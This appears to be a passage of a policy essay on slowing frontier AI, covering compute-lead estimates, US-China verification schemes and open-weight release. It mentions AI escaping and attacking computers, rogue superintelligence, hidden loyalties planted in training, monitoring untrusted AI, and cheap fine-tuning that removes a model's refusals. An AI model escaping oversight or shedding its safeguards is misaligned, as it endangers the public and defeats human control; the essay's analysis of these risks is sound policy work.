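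The nine-month rule would be far more restrictive than Amodei's wait. Because Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, American engineers would do their research with models slightly weaker than the best Chinese ones. The United States would then have to rely on its larger supply of chips to stay ahead.

Lifland and colleagues think the limit on risk is the best option if governments can implement it well. It would let a company move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, and would reward it for choosing a safer but less efficient method. Their example would require each company to keep the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe below 1 percent a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would have a total risk of about 11 percent, which few people would consider safe. Assessors also probably could not measure such a risk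 to the nearest percentage point. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements would be subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

### What the compute lead would buy

Avi Parrack's article for Forethought is the most detailed attempt to show that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. He argues that its lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead in computing capacity, which he thinks would take China years to erase. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the figure at about seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made the general argument earlier, comparing the two countries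 to manufacturers with different numbers of factories. With less compute, China can still build competitive models, but it can't use AI as widely or try as many approaches.

More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but research doesn't speed up in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster when their models are equally capable. On this estimate, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory would need about four times the compute to double its speed.

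Because research compute has diminishing returns, cutting it slows research less than proportionally. If the American laboratory halved its research compute, its research would run at 71 percent of its old speed, which is still 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's. It could match the Chinese laboratory with only 29 percent of its research compute and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack also suggests a less drastic option, in which the American laboratory would use twice as much research compute as China. Its research would then be about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would still grow.

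These margins depend on how strongly speed responds to compute, which nobody knows precisely. If the exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the laboratory's original advantage falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, and halving its research compute leaves it 1.2 times as fast as its rival. If the exponent is 0.7, the advantage is 2.4 before the cut and 1.5 after it. The American laboratory stays ahead in all three cases because it still has more research compute than its rival.

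But because of the same diminishing returns, a mild cap on compute would do little to slow research. To halve a laboratory's research speed, a government would have to take away three-quarters of its research compute. The 70 and 25 percent minimums proposed by Lifland and colleagues might be severe enough. Suppose an American laboratory now spends half its compute on research, and the minimums cut this to 5 percent. With a square-root return, its research speed falls by about two-thirds. If its Chinese counterpart carries on as before, the American laboratory will then work at 59 percent of the Chinese laboratory's speed.

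Parrack also argues that the United States could put far more AI to work than China. If the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, China could put half a unit into research and one American laboratory could match it. That would leave the United States with 8.5 units and China with 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack thinks the American surplus could supply several AI defenders for every AI attacker and still leave plenty for the economy.

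However, the United States has at least three companies at the frontier, and each would want to match China on its own. The table shows the American surplus as a multiple of China's, assuming China spends half its compute on research.

| American lead in total compute | One laboratory matches China | Three do | Five do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 9 to 1 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 to 1 | 19 | 17 | 15 |

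The American surplus remains large even in the least favourable case, but its ratio to China's surplus is a misleading measure of safety because it rises when China tries harder to catch up. If China put three-quarters of its compute into research and three American laboratories each matched it, the American surplus would be 27 times China's, mostly because China would have so little left for anything else. Most American compute also belongs to private companies that use it to serve paying customers, so a government could not quickly switch it to running large numbers of AI defenders.

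Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not in the full version of his article, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* This seems the most serious threat to his argument, because it would remove each American laboratory's advantage without changing the national totals. Suppose the leading American laboratory has a ninth of American compute, as much as all of China has, and both China and the laboratory spend half of their compute on research. They would work at the same speed. If the laboratory halved its research compute, it would fall to 71 percent of China's speed. American companies could respond by pooling their compute, but that would bring back the dangers of a single national project.

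Amodei also considers the possibility that export controls on chips fail. If the American lead shrank to 3 to 1 and three laboratories each matched Chinese research, the surplus would fall from 15 times China's to 3 times. He therefore wants stricter export controls alongside pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

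Parrack adds that pacing might not slow development. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have avoided some of these delays. The argument is plausible for a company that has had serious accidents, but it does not show that the whole industry would move as fast under a speed limit.

### Whether slowing down would slow China too

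Lifland and colleagues think a domestic speed limit would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They learn through distillation, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities through research but works only with models they can access. They also learn by stealing weights or research ideas. A speed limit would leave American companies with weaker models and fewer new ideas for Chinese companies to copy.

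The record gives this claim some support. A laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would lengthen its lead by about eleven months every two years, yet China has stayed within fourteen months of the frontier. Copying is an obvious explanation, along with the research that companies publish openly. But compute may also have mattered less to the speed of research in earlier years, when AI did little of the work.

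Suppose, for example, that China is seven months behind and keeps pace with the United States only by copying, so that both countries make one month of progress each month. Without copying, China would advance at 53 percent of that speed, as Parrack's estimate implies. American companies can continue at full speed or slow to half speed.

| | China continues to copy | American companies stop the copying |
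|---|---|---|
| **US at full speed** | The lead stays at seven months | The lead grows by almost six months a year |
| **US at half speed** | The lead disappears after 14 months | The lead hardly changes |

If copying continues, American pacing slows China only after China has caught up and has nothing left to copy. China would then advance slightly faster than the United States. If American companies can stop the copying, they can halve their speed and keep almost all of their lead. Whether the United States can pace without losing its lead therefore depends heavily on security, especially on whether companies can protect their weights from state hackers. Parrack wants the United States to use the time it gains from pacing to secure its laboratories.

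Anthropic has begun work of this kind, restricting its most sensitive models to special computing clusters and finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But slowing the frontier makes theft more tempting in one respect, because a stolen model stays useful for longer.

A speed limit that imposes a waiting period might let an American company sell a new model while forbidding the company to use it for its own research. A Chinese company that got access through a front company could start distilling the model at once or use it to write research code, so the rule would hold back only the company that built it. Delaying the public release as well would largely prevent this. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse, which also keeps those models from distillers.

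### Disputes over the proposals

Even if China did catch up, the consequences are debatable. Stefan Bauschard, an education writer, accepts in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He argues that a slightly better model would not bring military domination by itself, because factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Amodei would probably answer that a country should not wait to find out, and Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI.

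Critics also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit themselves and shut out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation before. In June, some sceptics dismissed its warnings about self-improving AI as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote of a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. That criticism looks weaker now. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap, and that Anthropic has reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

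Even if the danger of self-improvement is real, the rules could still favour the companies that helped write them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after it announced the delay, so caution isn't always bad for business. Amodei's proposals include some protection against regulatory capture. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, states could pass stricter laws, and complying with the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. But a speed limit also tends to preserve the companies' ranking at the time it begins, and the proposals would do less about that. A challenger that reached the frontier would face the same limits just as it was about to overtake the leaders.

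Many safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that the measures are too weak. Nothing obliges Anthropic to keep its 14-day wait, which it describes as an experiment, or its competitors to adopt one. Häggström compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thinks the driver has to stop rather than just slow down. Supporters of this position, known as Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, want a company to stop even if its competitors carry on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has a related objection to Amodei's hope that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top" on safety. He argues that leading that race while building frontier models encourages other companies to race on capabilities as well as safety.

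Amodei and Häggström disagree mainly about what the extra time can achieve. If researchers can learn to control AI by studying today's models, each month of delay is useful, and a company that stopped completely would lose its influence over the others. If they can't, slower progress only postpones the disaster. The incidents of 2026 have given researchers much to study, which supports Amodei's view, but he has not shown that a year or two would be enough. Häggström is right about the 14 days in either case, because a company's voluntary wait can test how a rule might work, but only a binding rule would remove the pressure from competitors.

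China objects that pacing is a "Cold War tactic", and the charge has some basis. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls on chips, and Parrack recommends pacing partly because the United States could do it without losing its lead. The Chinese government could see this as an attempt to keep China behind while AI advances at a speed that suits the United States. But whatever the motives, slower American progress gives China more time to respond and less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough. The two governments have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so the export controls haven't prevented all cooperation.

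### Reducing risk without slowing down

Supporters of "radical optionality" think governments can reduce the risk without slowing anyone down yet. Because nobody knows how dangerous AI will become, they would rather prepare governments to act quickly later than limit research now. Governments could prepare by hiring experts, measuring what models can do, requiring companies to report incidents, improving security and drafting emergency powers. The July statement comes close to this view, since its signatories wanted the option to buy time but did not say when anyone should use it. Supporters could accept much of Amodei's proposed law, including risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, while rejecting the speed limit.

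Measures like these would give up less of the lead over China than pacing would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race with China by only 1 or 2 percent. These measures would also be useful if a government later decided to slow down. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to pace their research today with little preparation, but they think preparing first would make pacing more effective and reduce its downsides.

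Knowing when to use the option is difficult. Suppose officials need three months to confirm a warning, settle their disagreements and order companies to stop. If AI is doing most of the research by then and progress is four times as fast as today, the companies will make what would now be a year's progress before the order takes effect. They could also argue, as they can now, that the evidence was not yet clear and that China was close behind. A waiting period set in law would avoid some of this delay because it would begin automatically whenever a company finished training a much stronger model.

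## Agreements between the United States and China to slow or halt AI

A waiting period in American law would not bind Chinese companies. If the United States wants China to slow down too, the two governments will need an agreement that lets each verify the other's compliance, because neither trusts the other to keep a promise. Two research groups have written detailed agreements of this kind. The one from MIRI would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while the one from the AI Futures Project would let AI advance at a speed that both countries set together.

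### A halt or a rising ceiling

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from the view, held by many experts, that future AI has around a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that MIRI published in November 2025, they propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. Developers would need approval and monitoring to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could train smaller models freely. People could keep using existing models.

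This limit is so severe that no company could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released almost two years ago, in January 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft would also require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, 16 of them would take two weeks to perform 10²² operations (FLOP) and four years to perform 10²⁴. With today's algorithms, a few chips outside the monitored facilities would matter little.

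But algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. After five years, a training run of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which needs no approval under the draft, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of improvement by itself.

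The coalition would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to make a halt work without it. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

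The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a different agreement, called Plan A, in a year-by-year story. The project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal around 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal would set the pace of AI development. Companies would train models only in data centres that both countries inspect, and only up to a shared capability limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop at AI that matches the best human experts and put huge numbers of these systems to work on how to control stronger ones. Because the systems might not be trustworthy, they would stay in guarded data centres, monitored by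 AI from other companies and countries.

This would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Under Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2037, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

The most unusual part of Plan A is "total research transparency". Anyone in the world could see whatever a company's AI researchers can see, including training code and the results of experiments, and could run the same experiments. Customers' data would stay private, and the weights would stay secret even from the company's researchers.

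In Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains the appeal of making all research public. When METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. If all research were public, outside scientists could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about. They could also find out whether someone had trained a model to have a secret loyalty, which was one of the main worries about a single national project.

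| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe | Delay superintelligence by about ten years |
| **Training** | None above 10²⁴ FLOP | Up to a shared ceiling that rises |
| **Research** | Bans on dangerous topics | All of it public, with bans on using some techniques |
| **Computing capacity** | May remain and grow, under monitoring | Grows about 100-fold by 2033 |
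| **Who decides** | A council of the United States and China, which others may join | Each country regulates its own companies within limits that all agree on |
| **Response to cheating** | Sanctions first, then action to disrupt the project | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres |

### How each side would check the other

Both plans base verification on chips. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing, because frontier AI requires it.

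The two governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and investigators could trace many of the others through chip companies' sales records. Scher and colleagues also propose compulsory reporting, intelligence work, inspections of suspicious sites and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that old chips will still matter when new ones outnumber them, as they soon will, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't fall when factories make more.

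American export controls have created a black market in AI chips, so the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are. Even if it sincerely wanted a deal, it couldn't prove that it had declared them all. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

Controlling the supply of new chips is easier because few companies are involved, including the designers Nvidia and Huawei and the manufacturers TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. The two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to the factories. Part of such a system already exists. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that make chipmakers verify who their customers are and how well those customers guard the chips.

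Licensed owners would then move their chips to sites that the other country's inspectors could visit. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because today's technology doesn't allow reliable remote checks.

Next, inspectors would have to establish what the chips were computing, mainly to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. One method is recomputation, in which a device called a network tap records the data going into and out of a group of chips, and a separate computer repeats a random sample of the work. If the results match those of an approved model, the chips did what their owner declared. If inspectors repeated one job in every thousand, a data centre that ran a single forbidden job would probably escape notice, but one that ran 5,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance of doing so.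 Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, so even a small sample could reveal it.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering company Amodo describes a pilot version of this system that it is building for one rack of Nvidia chips. Verifying a whole data centre run by a government that may want to cheat would be much harder. Simpler checks probably won't be enough. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that inspectors will need more than totals such as the amount of computation that went into a model or the share of chips doing training.

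The last step is to build safeguards into the chips. A chip might report its location, or stop working unless it regularly received a code from the other country. Tamper-resistant chips would let inspectors visit less often and let owners use the chips more freely. But nobody has yet shown that such a chip could withstand a determined state that had physical possession of it.

| Step | Available now | Still missing |
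|---|---|---|
| **Find existing chips** | Sales records, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers | A register that both governments trust |
| **Control new chips** | Export licences, checks on customers | Auditors from both countries in every factory |
| **Move chips to inspected sites** | Large commercial data centres | Sites open to a rival's inspectors but secure against its spies |
| **Monitor what chips compute** | Inspectors on site, a pilot on one rack | Recomputation for whole data centres that protects secrets |
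| **Build in guarantees** | Crude off switches | Chips that resist tampering by a state |

According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment for Plan A should take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If these cost estimates are even roughly right, money is not the main obstacle.

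Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches, including security features on chips and monitoring devices attached to them. No single approach has to be perfect. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, and they were fully independent, a violation would escape all six less than 2 percent of the time. However, several of the six depend on equipment that is not ready.

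Some activities will probably fall outside any agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. An army might let foreigners inspect a data centre, but it is much less likely to let them examine the software in its drones.

### What a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. It also assumes that each government will try to cheat as much as it can, so the safety of Plan A depends on what either could do with the remaining 1.5 percent.

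Comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the project, quote its underlying estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could withhold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of detection.

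A hidden project with 1.5 million of these chips would have more than 90,000 times as many as MIRI would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 22 minutes. MIRI's draft would have failed completely if a project of this size existed. Plan A can tolerate one because it relies on the hidden project being too slow to matter before the deal has achieved its purpose.

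The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, or very fast recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. As a rough illustration, suppose the leading company was using 15 percent of the world's compute for research before the deal and would have reached superintelligence in one more year. A hidden project with 1.5 percent, a tenth as much, would need about five years, and one with 0.5 percent would need about eleven.

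Faster algorithms would shorten these times by letting the same chips do more. In the table, the hidden project starts with the same one-year task, and outside research makes its chips more productive by a fixed factor every year.

| Hidden share of world compute | No outside progress | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 0.5% | 11 years | 5 years | 3 years |
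| 0.15% | 25 years | 7 years | 4 years |

The AI Futures Project used a more detailed model, so these figures don't disprove its estimate. But they suggest that "more than a decade" holds only if the hidden project is well below 1.5 percent and gets little help from new algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, even a very small project would finish within about four years.

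Kokotajlo argues against worrying too much about a hidden project. Anyone who thinks one could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips should also think that the leading companies, with far more, could get there in a few months, and so should want a deal even more urgently. This is a good reply to people who would rather have no agreement, but a weaker one to people who want a different agreement, because under Plan A the legal projects stop at the ceiling and the hidden one doesn't. The risk depends on whether the hidden project can finish before the two governments are ready for superintelligence, however fast the companies would have been without a deal.

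The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices instead of specialised chips would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could organise secretly. Consumer devices could become a threat if economic growth made them far more plentiful, in which case the project proposes taxing them or having manufacturers redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI.

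### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A slows algorithmic progress but lets the number of chips grow, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought uses the project's figures, in which computing capacity grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

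The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, each country would destroy the other's new data centres, returning both to roughly the computing capacity they had before the deal. The threat resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, except that the two countries arrange in advance for their data centres to be vulnerable.

The United States and China could each give the other the power to disable its AI chips in two ways. American chips could be made to need regular codes from China to keep working, and Chinese chips to need codes from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, near its rival. In Kokotajlo's example, American data centres go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada. China could then seize or destroy the American chips with much less risk of starting a world war than if it fired missiles at Virginia.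 Kokotajlo thinks host countries would agree in return for money, jobs and some influence over AI, and says other countries could replace Canada and Mongolia if they refused.

An agreement to slow or halt AI would work only if each government could detect cheating and act on it before the cheater benefited. Forethought thinks a delay of a few days might be too long if an intelligence explosion takes a week. Enforcement would be harder with more participants. For example, if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

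Whether a government would carry out the threat is an even harder question. If China discovered that the United States was cheating, it would have a reason not to destroy the American data centres, because the United States would retaliate by destroying China's. Nuclear powers are restrained by the same fear. The attacks would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild, so by the late 2030s the two countries would be destroying most of both economies. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has a little under twice as much compute as China in 2040, but each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, and the United States has ten times as many of those.

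Kokotajlo argues that the growing cost is partly a strength, because both countries have more to lose by breaking the deal every year that it lasts. That is true, but the same cost makes the threat of punishment less credible. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would give military decisions to AI under a deal meant to stop people losing control of it, and a single false alarm could wreck both countries' economies.

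Forethought proposes starting with the opposite approach, banning new chip factories and data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. A growing stock of chips then couldn't speed up an intelligence explosion. Governments could also change course easily, since they can allow more chips later but would hate to destroy valuable ones. However, the AI Futures Project chose to expand compute because new algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a hidden project. Larger models may also be safer than more efficient ones, because developers can build them to reason in plain English instead of in a form that people can't read. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A based on limiting compute might be easier to enforce, and Forethought is unsure which version is safer.

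The choice depends partly on how dangerous AI is without a deal. If the present race is almost certain to end in extinction, there is little to lose by making a later explosion faster. But someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and doubts that an explosion could happen at all while chips are scarce, could reasonably think that Plan A makes things worse.

### Disputes over the terms

Neither plan fully explains how the two countries would settle a disagreement. Under Plan A, if one country dislikes what another is researching, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it", as quoted in Planned Obsolescence. If American companies wanted to raise the ceiling because their tests looked good, but Chinese officials thought the tests were worthless, the scenario has no voting rule to settle the dispute. Kokotajlo admits that his group skipped over how much power each country would have. He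 imagines something like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. But that alliance had a common enemy, and it fell apart soon after the enemy was defeated.

MIRI's draft has a clearer structure, with an executive council that begins with only two members so that it can act quickly. The council could still deadlock, but a deadlock would be less dangerous under a halt because the existing limits would stay in force. That protection would weaken if the limits had to be lowered every year to keep up with better algorithms, since both countries would have to consent to each reduction.

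Inspecting what a rival's data centre is computing could also reveal new algorithms, military work or customers' private questions. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Plan A removes much of the problem by making the research public, so that only customers' data and the model weights need protection.

But published research would also help anyone running a hidden project. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the participating countries then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A government that ignored the ban could try the forbidden techniques at once. The AI Futures Project replies that it would heavily limit dangerous progress in algorithms. Those limits would help only if they applied before publication, because nobody can withdraw a published discovery. This seems to be the weakest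 point in Plan A, since the transparency meant to make cheating in legal projects easier to detect would also speed up hidden projects.

Agreements between rivals often don't last. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years. If an AI agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years but only a 21 percent chance of surviving thirty. The AI Futures Project cites this risk as a reason to keep developing AI, so that the two countries can finish what they need to do within a decade or two. MIRI replies that researchers may need much longer than that to learn to control superintelligence, and that leaders can end a long halt early if it proves unnecessary.

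For many Americans the main objection will be that the United States would lose its lead. Kokotajlo says that it would give up its lead in algorithms but not in compute. But its lead in compute would shrink, according to figures that Forethought takes from the scenario. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute and China has 8 percent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent, so the American advantage falls from ten to one to less than two to one. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be in a much better position to win a race than it is today. Forethought fears that such a victory could leave the world under a single dictator, although it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

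Kokotajlo answers that the concession would make the deal attractive to China, and that negotiators could ask for something in return. He suspects that Chinese leaders don't currently take loss of control very seriously, and that they think time is on their side. They might change their minds if they saw more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or concluded that they couldn't catch up. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

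Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States would also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues call this a drawback, but they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would reach the frontier after a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They therefore want the coalition to bring in nearly every state, first with offers of security and access to AI, then with sanctions, and as a last resort by disrupting a project that threatens to produce superintelligence.

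Critics of both plans also fear that governments would use control over chips to control people. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections without turning a country into a police state. The comparison works for chip rules, which would fall on a few large companies, but less well for MIRI's draft, under which governments would also track researchers and what they study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states could abuse these powers, but argue that the present path is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

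### How close governments are to a deal

Neither government is close to accepting either plan. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and the AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, but he supports it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

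US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress.

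The bill has a similar aim to MIRI's draft but would bind only the United States, which could be a weakness depending on how China responded. Kokotajlo now doubts the usual assumption among treaty supporters that the United States will not restrain its own companies until China does the same. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, he regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks it would be easier to start with serious American regulation, because many voters want it whatever China does, and that this regulation would make a deal more likely.

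The AI incident hotline that the two governments agreed to set up in 2026 is a small step towards cooperation. One government could use it to warn the other that an AI agent had escaped and was attacking foreign computers, so that the other didn't mistake an accident for an act of war. But the hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, and neither can use it to check whether the other is telling the truth. MIRI's plan for reaching its agreement in stages also begins with confidence-building measures, well before any limits on training.

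The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would commit neither country to slowing down, but it would help if both governments suddenly decided to. In a minority of the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, the United States and China do turn to a global shutdown of AI, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent system has gone rogue. Kokotajlo's middle estimate is that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2028. If the monitoring equipment takes one to two years to develop, work that starts in January 2027 will finish between January 2028 and January 2029.

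## Releasing model weights to everyone

Under Plan A, AI companies would publish their research but keep their models' weights secret. Companies that release open-weight models usually publish the weights but keep much of their research to themselves. Supporters of open release think it makes countries safer, because more people can inspect AI and nobody has to depend on a few suppliers. Opponents object that it gives AI to criminals and hostile states, and that nobody can take back the weights once they are released.

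### What changes when weights are public

A customer of a closed model sends each request to the developer's computers. The developer can refuse the request, keep a record of it or ban the customer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computers, where the developer can do none of this.

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training is part of the weights, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in August 2026, refused about 95 percent of harmful requests in one assessment. Testers cut this to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and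 Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which harmless-looking fine-tuning did this, and notes that standard tests often miss the effect.

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can withdraw the model the same day. With an open-weight model, it can only delete its own copy and ask others to do the same. A licence can forbid certain uses but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, which their licence prohibited.

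Not everyone who downloads a large model can run it. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), far more than an ordinary laptop has. But a criminal group can rent a suitable server, so the hardware requirement keeps out casual users more than determined ones.

An open-weight model is less open than an open-source program, which comes with the code people need to check and rebuild it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold. Without them, outsiders can run and alter the model but can't reproduce it or check the training data for material meant to give the model a hidden loyalty. Publishing only the weights therefore allows nearly all the misuse that a full release would, but only part of the scrutiny.

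### Why openness might make a country safer

A hospital that relies on a closed model has to stop any work that depends on it if the supplier goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or withdraws the model. With its own copy of an open-weight model, the hospital can carry on, and patient records never leave the building. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists private hosting and independence from the supplier's changes among the benefits of openness in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. However, if thousands of hospitals download the same model, they also share its flaws.

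Outside researchers can study a published model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow, and AISI's transparency team does some of its work on open weights. Supporters often compare this with open-source software, in which many volunteers find and fix mistakes, but the comparison is only partly right. Nobody can read billions of weights and correct a mistake the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, and a corrected version does not replace the copies that people have already downloaded.

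Openness can also limit the power of the largest companies. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns that a government could lose its power to protect national security if one AI supplier became too big to fail. Open-weight models give customers alternatives to the largest suppliers. But CNAS adds that having many suppliers makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

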